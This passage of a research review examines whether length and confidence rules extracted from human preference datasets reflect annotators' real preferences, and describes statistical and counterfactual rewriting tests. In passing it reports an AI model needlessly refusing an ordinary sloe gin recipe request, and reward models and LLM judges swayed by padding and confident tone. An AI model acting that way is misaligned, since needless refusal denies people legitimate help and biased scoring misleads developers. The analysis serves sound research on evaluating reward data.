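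A related rule reverses between datasets. Responses that emphasised neutrality over providing information lost about 59% of the time on Chatbot Arena but won 58% of the time on PRISM. The same model applied the same wording of the rule to both datasets, so wording doesn't explain the reversal. The conversations differ, though, because PRISM encouraged its annotators to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, where many people may not want a language model to take sides.

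Movva and colleagues found several features related to confidence, all with length held constant:

| Dataset | Feature | Effect on chance of winning | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 points | 22% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points | 23% |
| Community Alignment | makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 point | 12% |
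| Reddit | gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points | 12% |
| PRISM | asserts definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 points | 23% |
| PRISM | expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 points | 12% |
| PRISM | declines to give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |

Definitive answers score better on Reddit, but definitive opinions score worse on PRISM. The Reddit labels come from upvotes on comments, many of which answer requests for advice. Someone who asks how to fix a dripping tap may well want a definitive answer, but may object to an equally definitive opinion on abortion.

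On PRISM, expressing uncertainty and giving definitive opinions both lower a response's chance of winning, so a single scale from hesitant to confident can't describe what these annotators wanted. Movva and colleagues conclude that they wanted the model to engage with the subject, but in a balanced way. For example, a response could state firmly what a country's abortion law is and stay neutral on what it should be. Whether such a response counts as confident depends on how the rule is worded.

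*Feedback Forensics* appears to contradict the other two studies. Findeis and colleagues report that PRISM's annotators, much like voters on Chatbot Arena, favoured responses that make "more confident statements". The findings may still be compatible, because a response can make confident statements of fact without taking a definitive stance on a controversy. Their measure also does not control for length, so some of the apparent preference for confidence could be a preference for longer responses.

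The ICAI table also contains two rules that sound alike but had opposite associations with votes. Chatbot Arena voters tended to choose the response with a definitive stance, yet they rejected the one that "avoids acknowledging complexity of the issue" 62% of the time. Perhaps people will accept a firm answer as long as it doesn't ignore an obvious difficulty. An extracted list that included only one of these rules would give a very one-sided account of the same votes.

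The HH-RLHF result also combines responses that express uncertainty, which may still answer the question, with responses that deflect it, which people have good reason to reject. The 14-point penalty therefore does not cleanly measure how much annotators dislike hedging. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these labels may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty.

The features in the table do not match exactly across datasets because each dataset has its own autoencoder. A more direct comparison used one language model to apply the same 12 written descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Many effects still varied widely, and some changed sign. For example, flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt on HH-RLHF. The differences between datasets are therefore not just a result of how the features were described.

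### Errors in the votes on confidence

GPT-4o-mini, which voted in the ICAI bias study, is much better at judging length than confidence. It agreed with Findeis and colleagues 91% of the time on which response was more verbose, but only 70% on which was more confident.

Errors of this kind can hide a preference. If the voting model picks the right response with probability q, and its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' choices, then a rule whose true accuracy is a will have a measured accuracy of:

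qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

With q = 0.7, a measured accuracy of 57.1% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 68%. With q = 0.91, it corresponds to about 59%. The equal scores of the length and definitive-stance rules on Chatbot Arena could therefore reflect preferences of quite different strength. These figures are only illustrations, because "more confident" and "definitive stance without nuance" are different traits. The errors may also not be random. If a model tends to label longer responses as more confident, its errors could make a preference for confidence look stronger than it is.

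Models are also poor at judging when a trait applies. GPT-4o-mini and the human reviewers agreed on whether verbosity was relevant to a pair only 52% of the time, about the rate expected from random answers. So the coverage figures in the ICAI table are less trustworthy than the accuracy figures, as are rankings that depend on coverage.

### Labels from AI models

Human and AI labels can be compared directly in MultiPref because human annotators and GPT-4-Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs. GPT-4-Turbo favoured the same traits as the humans. Verbosity had a strength of 0.38 in its labels and 0.30 to 0.37 in the human labels, while structured formatting had 0.29 and 0.22 to 0.26 respectively. Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI labels may follow simpler rules of thumb, which a list of traits can capture more easily.

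The evidence for that explanation is weak for verbosity. GPT-4-Turbo's score is 0.01 above the non-experts', well within the margin of error, and the gap between experts and non-experts is several times larger. The difference is clearer for formatting. Confidence is not among the five traits on which the annotators differed most, so the gap between any two sets of labels on it was at most about 0.06.

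In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered responses to see whether the judges' verdicts would change, rather than extracting rules from existing AI labels. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts with pairs that people have already labelled. To test for a preference for assertiveness, a language model rewrites the worse response to sound more confident and the better one to sound less so, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The length test works the same way. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checks each rewritten pair, and the researchers discard those where its verdict no longer matches the human label. Of the 500 pairs sampled for each test, 291 remained for length and 351 for assertiveness.

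The main score is the share of a judge's originally correct choices that become wrong after the rewriting. The researchers tested 18 judges, including seven reward models. For length, the share ranged from 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 73.8% for Auto-J-13B, a smaller model trained specifically to judge responses. For assertiveness, it ranged from 5.9%, again for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 68.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, another specialised judge. Length changed more choices than assertiveness for 15 of the 18 judges.

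How often a reward model agreed with people on ordinary pairs was a poor guide to this weakness. On the original length pairs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B were right 84.5% and 84.2% of the time. After the rewriting, the first lost 38.2% of its correct choices and the second only 15.5%.

Some of the changed choices probably have nothing to do with bias. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times but also from wrong to right 291 times, even though the changes were meant to make the task harder. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times. The low scores of the best judges may therefore be largely ordinary inconsistency, which is a much less plausible explanation for the high scores of the worst. The filter may also make the problem look smaller than it is.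 If the added length or confidence swayed Gemini 2.5 Pro, the filter would have removed the pairs most likely to mislead other judges.

All 18 judges date from 2025 or earlier, and their scores vary too widely to support a single figure for "AI labels". The scores also can't be used to predict how often a length rule would match a judge's labels on ordinary data, because JudgeBiasBench always gives the extra length to the worse response. In most preference datasets the better response is often the longer one, so a judge that follows length will frequently choose the same response as one that follows quality.

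## Finding where the correlation comes from

A length or confidence rule can fit a dataset because of the people who labelled it, the responses they chose between, or the language model that wrote the rule. The source determines what is wrong, if anything. If annotators missed errors in confident text, some labels are wrong. If they picked complete responses that happened to be long, the labels are fine and the only problem is that the rule names length instead of completeness.

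### Shortcuts in annotators' judgements

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether the tone of a response affects how people judge it. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some requests, they also told the model to respond in one of four ways: cautiously and uncertainly, as if the topic were unfamiliar; authoritatively and persuasively; in simple language; or in complex language. The annotators did not see these instructions. The other requests served as a baseline.

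The experiment produced 1,500 outputs and 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each output was. The researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves, because the instructions might change how many errors the models actually made. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of the comparison below.

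| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistent with the request, crowdworkers | Inconsistent with the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers and the researchers ranked the instructions in opposite order by the number of factual errors they found in the outputs. Crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious outputs, where the researchers found the fewest. In the assertive outputs, crowdworkers reported less than a tenth as many errors as the researchers did.

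The researchers' figures are the less reliable side of the comparison. They rest on about 60 outputs per instruction, fewer after excluding refusals, so the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, so the instruction changed length as well as tone.

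Crowdworkers may have missed so much because they spent little time on each pair. Their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error.

An earlier experiment in the same paper points to another cause. Annotators sometimes saw a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant but no more likely to be false, yet annotators marked these responses as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of a response and let it influence their other judgements. A confident tone could create a good first impression in the same way.

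Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues doubt that this figure can show a causal direction, since assertive responses may be better, or good responses may come across as assertive. The cautious instruction also made some responses less useful. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin. Annotators could give that response a low rating because it was unhelpful, regardless of its tone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that confident wording makes hurried annotators miss errors, but not that missed errors explain the higher ratings.

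Hosking and colleagues also reported a preliminary finding that Llama 2 13B was more assertive than Command 52B at the same quality rating. Meta had trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without reinforcement learning. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused the difference in assertiveness.

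*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared versions of the same models. The base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 produced more hedges, such as "I think it's", than expressions of certainty. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the pattern reversed. A version of GPT-3 with only supervised fine-tuning still hedged more often than it expressed certainty, which suggests that the feedback stage caused the reversal.

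However, the same paper's results point to a different likely explanation. The researchers expected annotators to favour expressions of certainty, and searched for them in four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. These expressions appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, and hedges appeared in 4.47% and 5.02%. In direct comparisons, annotators chose plain text slightly more often than text with either kind of expression. These small differences support a rule against hedging better than a rule in favour of confidence, although counting phrases doesn't show whether a hedge was justified.

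Plain text may already sound confident enough. In a trivia game from the same paper, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with an expression of certainty. They relied on hedged answers only about 10% of the time. A later experiment, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), adds weak evidence in the same direction. Acceptance of correct statements fell from 87% to 49% when the AI wrongly hedged them, but there were only 13 such statements, and the fall across all correct statements was not statistically significant.

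Newer reward models also penalise hedging. *One Bias After Another* added expressions of uncertainty to right and wrong answers. Every reward model tested scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was the hedged one. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, describes similar results for a reward model and for a language model trained with direct preference optimization.

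Annotators may also have no preference until asked for one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of behavioural research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from cues in the question. For such an annotator, length could be the cue. In two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistencies were biased in particular directions, so collecting more labels would not average them out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Those judgements concerned harm, not style, and nobody has established that length has a comparable effect.

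If annotators relied on a shortcut that produced the rule, the rule should predict their preferences best where facts are hard to check, and less well when they know the subject. The MultiPref results are consistent with this, since experts favoured verbose responses a little less than non-experts did. But experts still favoured them, so either they used the same shortcut or longer responses tended to have something else they wanted.

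### Detail, usable answers and too much hedging

The most obvious correlate of length is detail. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem, and then fell. People who wanted length for its own sake would have had little reason to mind the repetition. On Chatbot Arena, Findeis and colleagues measured a strength of 0.10 for "provides more examples" and 0.16 for verbosity. Examples make responses longer, so some votes for longer responses may have been votes for examples.

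*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work that tried to remove the influence of length, either by balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in the training data or by making a reward model score length separately. Both methods weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. On those prompts at least, the methods must have removed something the annotators wanted.

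If annotators prefer longer responses because they are more detailed, longer responses should lose their advantage when both responses are equally detailed. The labels would then be sound, but a developer who told an LLM judge to "prefer the longer response" would reward padding that the annotators did not reward.

Confident responses are often more usable. With no extra instruction, Llama 2 answered the sloe gin question by warning that making it at home might be illegal and advising against it. When instructed to be assertive, it began listing ingredients. Anyone who wanted a recipe would pick the second response because it answers the question, but a model asked to explain the choice could reasonably call that response "more confident".

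Findeis and colleagues suggest that annotators may have been reacting to models that hedge too much, and advise considering this before calling the preference for assertive responses a bias. The rule could depend entirely on which models wrote the responses. Suppose annotators' ideal is 3 on a five-point scale of assertiveness. If a cautious model writes responses at 1 and 2, annotators always choose the more assertive one, and the extracted rule is "prefer the confident response". If a later model writes responses at 4 and 5, they always choose the less assertive one, and the rule reverses even though their ideal is still 3.

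The phrase counts in *Relying on the Unreliable* fit this account quite well, because annotators preferred plain text to both hedged and emphatic text. An analyst who finds a confidence rule should therefore check which models wrote the responses and whether they were known for hedging. The labels may be right for those responses but still be a bad guide to how confident a model should become.

Findeis and colleagues are more worried about politics, where they found that rules favouring one-sided or definitive answers were common. A voter may choose the definitive response because they are tired of evasive answers or because they want the model to take their side, and we can't tell which from the label.

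### How developers made the pairs

Even careful annotators can only choose between the responses they see. Movva and colleagues found that in PRISM, which includes responses from 21 models, one response about abortion or religion might give substantial information while the other declined to discuss the topic. A confidence rule extracted from PRISM may therefore partly reflect how annotators judged refusals.

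In Community Alignment, where a single model wrote four responses with diverse values, the pairs differ more in whether a response brings up social justice, whether it offers practical steps or advice about mindset, and whether it is optimistic or critical. If no confidence rule were extracted from this dataset, that would be weak evidence that the annotators did not care about confidence.

Drawing on many models also creates correlations. Suppose one model is accurate and writes 300 words, while another is less accurate and writes 150. Annotators care only about accuracy and choose the first model's response 70% of the time. "Prefer the longer response" then matches the annotators' choice in 70% of these pairs. If the accurate model wrote both responses and length were unrelated to accuracy, the rule would match only half the time. A length rule that disappears in same-model pairs probably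 describes a difference between models. The compar:IA votes, which cover 104 models, could easily contain such rules.

Using a single model avoids that problem but can introduce another. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability and eco-friendly options lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, with length held constant. The two responses differ in this way in 13% of pairs. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation because 75% of the annotators identify as politically centre or left.

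Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was not relevant to the prompts. Suppose someone asks for birthday present ideas for their father, and one of the four responses is mostly about recycled materials. Rejecting that response is little evidence of the person's views on the environment. The instruction to write diverse responses may well have caused the problem, since the model had to bring in different values whether or not they suited the question.

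This explanation is uncertain. Political identity is a rough guide to environmental views, and people at the centre may hold almost any view. Reading examples is also not a controlled test. A better test would use prompts about the environment, where mentioning sustainability is appropriate. If the penalty disappeared on those prompts, irrelevance would be the likely cause. Movva and colleagues worry that a reward model may learn the penalty from the existing pairs and apply it to such prompts.

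A rule about length can be spurious in the same way. If a model makes some of its responses longer by adding warnings nobody asked for, annotators will tend to choose the shorter ones. The extracted rule will be "prefer the more concise response", even if the same annotators would have welcomed another paragraph of useful instructions.

### What the extracting model adds

The correlation may also come from outside the dataset. In inverse constitutional AI, the model that proposes principles has to explain every choice, including any that an annotator made at random. It will usually produce a plausible-sounding reason, and length and confidence are familiar ones.

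In real preference data, nobody knows the true reasons for the choices, so an invented reason is hard to recognise. Findeis and colleagues also tested their method on synthetic data where they did know the reasons. The labels in one dataset followed three arbitrary rules, about cats and dogs, two colours, and two flavours of ice cream. GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted six constitutions from it, and the worst included a rule favouring "stability and confidence in clothing choice" and another favouring "lightness, refreshment, and flavor". That constitution still reproduced 73% of the choices. Confidence played no part in the labels, and the model had apparently used it to explain a preference for one colour of clothing over another. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model and newer ones may keep closer to the true rule, but the task itself encourages models to explain a simple choice with a more impressive reason.

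Findeis and colleagues also point to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for cases where quite different models fit the same data about equally well. In their experiment on individual Chatbot Arena users, they ran the extraction six times for one user with 12 recorded choices. Each run produced a constitution of three principles. Five of the constitutions reproduced 11 of the choices, and one reproduced all 12.

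The constitution that matched every choice favoured responses that avoided anachronisms, left out irrelevant remarks about exercise, and gave context for the word "plagiarism". It does not mention detail, but one of the constitutions that matched 11 choices began with a preference for "a detailed and clear explanation". A developer who saw only that one would conclude that this user likes detail. GPT-4o matched 10 of the choices without any constitution, so these constitutions had only one or two choices left to explain.

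Twelve choices are very few. A larger dataset would rule out many of these constitutions, but not all of them, since the two different PRISM constitutions were equally accurate. Different models also often disagree about how to apply the same principle. If a length rule appears in one run and not the next, or only with one proposing model, it reflects the extraction more than the annotators' preferences. A rule that recurs across runs and models is more credible, though language models may share a bias toward certain explanations.

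### Does a rule matter if nobody followed it?

Findeis and colleagues argue that a harmful rule deserves attention even if no annotator used it. If the rule fits the data, a reward model trained on that data may learn it. The preference would then be much harder to notice among millions of parameters than in a written list. They suggest filtering the data or collecting more. Movva and colleagues also note that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause the annotators' choices.

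The clearest test concerns refusals. Chatbot Arena voters often chose a response that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the original labels and measured its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It scored 8.9%, while random guessing would score 25%. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the contrast between complying and refusing was strongest and trained again, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant change on the other questions. Both runs used the same pairs and base model, so the labels caused the difference, whatever the voters' reasons for their choices.

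The evidence for hedging is similar but less direct. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined a reward model trained on the four datasets in which annotators chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. The reward model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, openings with an expression of certainty 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86. If the Bradley-Terry formula applies to these averages, the gap of 5.89 points gives plain wording a 99.7% chance of beating a hedge. The researchers scored only opening phrases for questions about capital cities, so the effect on full responses would be smaller. But a slight tendency in the labels evidently became a strong preference in the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning greatly amplified a slight length skew in the preference data.

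*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined both the training labels and the resulting preferences. The researchers sampled 2,500 pairs from the training data of four reward models. When only one response in a pair had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then built counterfactual pairs, two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature.

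The reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of the pairs that tested lists, but on more than half of those that tested jargon. The strong tendency in the labels for lists had produced a preference that people largely shared, while the weak tendency for jargon accompanied a preference that they mostly did not share. A rule's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it might do. Across all five features tested, including length, the amount of the feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

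However, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured reward models that were all trained on the same data, so this comparison can't establish that the labels caused the preferences. Some preferences may have come from the language models that the reward models were built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from different base models on identical data, found lasting differences in their values, and traced these to the pretrained models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models tend to favour text from their own base model, even after accounting for the training data. A length rule in the preference data is therefore only one plausible reason for a reward model to favour long responses.

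The argument also holds only if the rule fits the data. For example, the AlpacaEval rule favouring redundant information had no support in the full dataset, so a reward model trained on all 648 pairs would have been unlikely to learn it. Before filtering, a developer should measure how well the rule fits the data that will train the model.

Within those limits, the argument is sound, and it applies to length and confidence as much as to openly harmful rules. But Findeis and colleagues warn that their method is very unlikely to find every harmful bias, so finding none is not evidence that the data is unbiased. Reward models also inherit preferences from their base models, so one trained on unbiased data could still favor long or confident responses.

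## Testing whether the feature drives the choices

The cheapest tests of an extracted rule such as "prefer the longer response" use the pairs already collected. They can rule out chance and expose some confounders. Rewriting responses and collecting new labels costs more, but it comes closer to showing whether annotators would still choose the longer response when only its length has been changed.

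### Ruling out chance

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a score like the length rule's 57% on Chatbot Arena could be luck. If they use a two-sided test at the 5% level and want an 80% chance of detecting a rule whose true accuracy is a, the number of covered pairs they need is about:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a)))² / (a − 0.5)²

The required number of pairs, n, is about 400 for an accuracy of 57% and about 85 for 65%. The length rule scored 52.2% on AlpacaEval, an accuracy that requires about 4,000 pairs, six times as many as that dataset contains. Only pairs that a rule applies to count toward n, so a rule about definitive stances that applies to 11.4% of pairs would need a dataset of about 3,500 pairs to reach 400.

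Even 400 may be too few, because the formula treats every label as independent, and labels from the same person tend to be similar. In their legal study, Yang and colleagues made the weaker documents the longer ones, and the lawyers' preference for the better documents fell by 26.7 percentage points. The 300 judgements came from only 12 lawyers, and an interval that allows for this runs from 11.3 to 41.1 points. Treating the judgements as independent would give an interval about half as wide.

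The number of candidate rules matters too. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidates for their bias study. If all 400 were useless and each were tested one-sided at the 5% level, about 20 would pass. Many candidates are rewordings of each other, so false positives tend to come in groups.

Small samples make this much worse. If 400 useless rules each covered 65 pairs and their votes were independent, the best of them would typically be right about 68% of the time. Inverse constitutional AI does not test whether its top-ranked rule could have ranked first by luck.

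A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Movva and colleagues use it when they check whether a description fits a feature. With 400 tests, however, a developer would need about 1,000 covered pairs to detect an accuracy of 57%. It is often easier to propose rules on one part of the data and test a few of them on the rest. A developer who decided to test only length before seeing any extracted list is running a single test and needs no correction.

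Collecting more pairs from the same source reduces random error but not confounding. Suppose the longer response wins 62% of the time only because it is usually more complete. A sample of 1,000 pairs would estimate that 62% to within about 3 points, and a sample of 100,000 to within about 0.3, but the larger sample wouldn't help the developer tell whether length or completeness drives the choices.

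### Looking at pairs where length and completeness disagree

The next test divides the pairs into groups, or strata, according to which response is more complete. Suppose annotators ignore length and choose the more complete response 70% of the time, and the longer response is the more complete one in 80% of pairs. In 1,000 pairs, the expected results are:

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Longer response chosen | Accuracy of the length rule |
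|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response is more complete | 800 | 560 | 70% |
| Shorter response is more complete | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |

The length rule is reasonably accurate overall, but it picks the wrong response in 70% of the pairs where the shorter response is more complete. If annotators had followed length and ignored completeness, the rule would have been right in 62% of those pairs and 62% of the rest.

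Annotators may also care about both. In that case, the unweighted average of the two groups' percentages is a rough measure of the effect of length. Here it is (70 + 30) / 2 = 50%, so length has no effect. If the groups had scored 75% and 45%, the average would be 60%, and length would add about 10 percentage points to a response's chance of winning.

The test depends on knowing which response is more complete. Suppose a language model judges this correctly 75% of the time and errs equally often in both groups. Of the 350 pairs it puts in the "shorter is more complete" group, 200 would belong in the other. The length rule would then score about 53% in that group instead of 30%, and 67% in the other. The average of the two would be 60%, so length would appear to add 10 points even if no annotator had considered length. A developer should therefore check a sample of the completeness judgements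 by hand before concluding that any length effect remains.

The second group may also be nearly empty. In Yang and colleagues' original data, the longer document was the better one in 99.3% of comparisons, which leaves about 11 of the 1,530 pairs. When they divided the pairs by the size of the gap in length, the better document won 64.0% of the comparisons with the smallest gaps (up to 337 words) and 65.7% of those with the largest (962 to 3,171 words). These similar rates don't rule out an effect of length, because the lawyers could have been responding to which document was longer without caring how much longer it was.

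In the reversed pairs, the new version of each weaker document was longer than the better document by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the better document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400. The better documents won 70.3% of the comparisons when they were longer and 43.7% when they were shorter.

The longer document won 70.3% of the time when it was the better one and 56.3% of the time when it was the weaker one. The average is 63.3%, so being longer added about 13 points to an even 50%. Everything else about the better documents added an estimated 7 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 13.2.

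These figures suggest that the lawyers responded to more than completeness as the researchers had defined it. But a model made to write 1,400 words instead of 600 may well add useful analysis, and the researchers acknowledge that the new versions may differ in quality as well as length. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the original pairs, but it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

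### Holding other features constant

A regression, like the one Movva and colleagues used to control for word count, applies the same idea to several features at once, including ones that vary by degree. For the 1,000 pairs in the table, a logistic regression would give completeness a clear positive coefficient and length a coefficient of zero.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) uses length and content as separate predictors. It measures length in characters, and content as the share of one response that the other does not cover, according to an automatic comparison of meaning. Separating them is useful because a response that repeats itself can be longer without having more unique content.

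Two predictors that nearly always move together are hard to separate. A common check is the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

The variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the proportion of a predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. In the study of citations, every factor was below 2, so length and content varied separately often enough to give usable estimates. In the worked example, the factor would be about 1.6. In the original legal data, a regression on which document was longer and which was better would have a factor of about 36, making the uncertainty in each coefficient six times what it would be if length and quality were unrelated. The regression would still run without an error, but its estimates would be almost useless.

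Regression can work very well when researchers can measure everything that matters. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) examines which numbers and names language models prefer. Larger numbers tend to have higher digit sums, so the researchers fitted a regression to ordinary choices, then tested it on new pairs that differed in one feature and matched as closely as possible on the others. Its predictions correlated with the results at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names, with average errors of about 5 and 8 percentage points, respectively.

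Responses to real prompts are much harder to analyze. A researcher can compute every relevant property of the number 40, but there is no complete list of what makes one explanation of inflation better than another. Unique content is only a rough measure of completeness, because irrelevant paragraphs and false claims also count as unique content. If annotators care about accuracy and nobody has measured it, a researcher may mistakenly attribute its effect to length. The same can happen with the identity of the model that wrote the response, though this is usually recorded and easy to add to the analysis.

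If a language model scores the responses for accuracy or completeness and those scores partly reflect length, controlling for them in the regression will also remove part of the length effect.

Adding more controls can make the answer worse. Suppose longer responses win because they have room for worked examples. Once the regression includes the number of examples, the coefficient on length will be near zero. This means the annotators did not reward extra words without examples, but shortening every response could still lower win rates by leaving less room for examples.

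Assertiveness has a similar problem because it is partly an effect of quality. When a model has learned a subject well, its answers contain fewer mistakes and need less hedging. A regression with only a crude measure of accuracy will attribute some of the value of that knowledge to the confident tone.

### Changing one feature by rewriting

Regression can adjust only for features that someone has measured. A counterfactual pair that differs only in the feature being tested would avoid this limit. Language models can easily produce counterfactual pairs, but they usually change more than the intended feature.

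Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to cancel many of these unwanted changes by rewriting twice. To test length, a language model first makes a response longer. It then rewrites that longer version to make it shorter again. The researchers compare the two rewrites and leave the original out:

effect of length = r(x, y′) − r(x, y″)

Here y′ is the longer rewrite, y″ is the shortened rewrite of y′, and r is the reward model's score for a response to prompt x. If the original is already long, the first rewrite shortens it and the second lengthens it again. Averaging the score differences over many responses gives the estimated effect.

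One test shows why the second rewrite helps. It added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much a reward model's score depended on the first letter. The effect should be close to zero. One review full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite began with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites, neither of which has typos, gives the correct answer of zero.

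As Reber and colleagues added typos to a larger share of the words, both a comparison of the original reviews and a single rewrite gave increasingly wrong estimates. The double rewrite's estimates stayed near zero. When they applied the double rewrite to several leading reward models, it gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. They conclude that much of what people call length bias in reward models may come from how it is measured.

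The method is cheap, at roughly $60 to rewrite about 25,000 film reviews twice. But its guarantee assumes that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the feature's effect without interacting with it.

The first assumption is doubtful for length. A model may add facts when it lengthens a response and remove them when it shortens one. The second rewrite cannot cancel this difference, because it is what distinguishes the two versions. Someone testing length alone should ask for repetition or wordier phrasing, then check that the longer version contains no new information.

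The effect of a feature may also depend on whether the response already has it. Reber and colleagues distinguish the effect of adding a feature to responses that lack it from the effect of removing it from responses that have it. For example, annotators might welcome another 100 words in a two-line response but hardly notice 100 words missing from a page, in which case an average of the two effects would describe neither well.

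### People and models judge the same rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite to make their counterfactual pairs, and tested LLM judges on them as well as reward models. The five features were length, lists and similar structure, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each. They took the majority of the three human judgements on each pair and calculated two figures:

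- Skew is the percentage of pairs in which the version with more of the feature wins.
- Miscalibration is the percentage of pairs in which a model disagrees with the human majority.

A model can match people on skew and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, if people and the model each preferred the longer version in half the pairs, but never in the same pairs, their skew would be equal and miscalibration would be 100%.

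Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. This fits the average correlations between the features and preference, which were slightly negative for people (−0.12) and clearly positive for a strong reward model (+0.36).

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs. People preferred it in 33.7%, or 30 of the 89 pairs that produced a clear majority. If people were indifferent to length, a count that low would be very unlikely by chance. The LLM judges also differed widely from people on length.

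The prompts for the length test came from Chatbot Arena, where longer responses win about 57% of the time. Yet people usually rejected a response that a model had made longer on request. The most natural explanation is that longer responses on Chatbot Arena tend to contain something voters want, which lengthening a response does not add.

These results may not apply to the original voters, though, because the experiment used different people. Its participants were paid, had passed a screening test, and had to justify every choice in writing, which probably made them read more carefully than a volunteer on a public website. Some voters may still use length as a shortcut. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that changing one feature at a time may make that feature easier to notice than it is in ordinary data.

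The prompt told GPT-4o to make the response longer and change nothing else, but the rewrites sometimes changed more than length. In the paper's sample pair about the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, and it replaces plain phrases with technical ones. People who rejected it may have disliked the jargon rather than the length.

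Some of the disagreement between models and people must come from noise in the human labels. The published agreement rate for length implies that all three people agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs. Even a model with exactly the average person's preferences would disagree with many of the two-to-one majorities. This noise is a bigger problem for miscalibration, which compares individual pairs, than for the large gap in skew.

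None of the five features is assertiveness, so a confidence rule needs its own pairs. These are hard to make because removing a hedge can also make a response less accurate. In the wine-stain example, the first response warns that the stain "may not come out". Deleting the warning makes the response more assertive, but it also implies that cold water and salt will remove the stain, which they may not. An annotator who prefers the original could be reacting to the tone or to the accuracy. It is better to use one set of pairs where the hedge reflects real uncertainty and another where the answer is well established. If annotators reject hedges only in the second set, they dislike needless hedging and have no general preference for confidence.

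### Testing the annotator who made the labels

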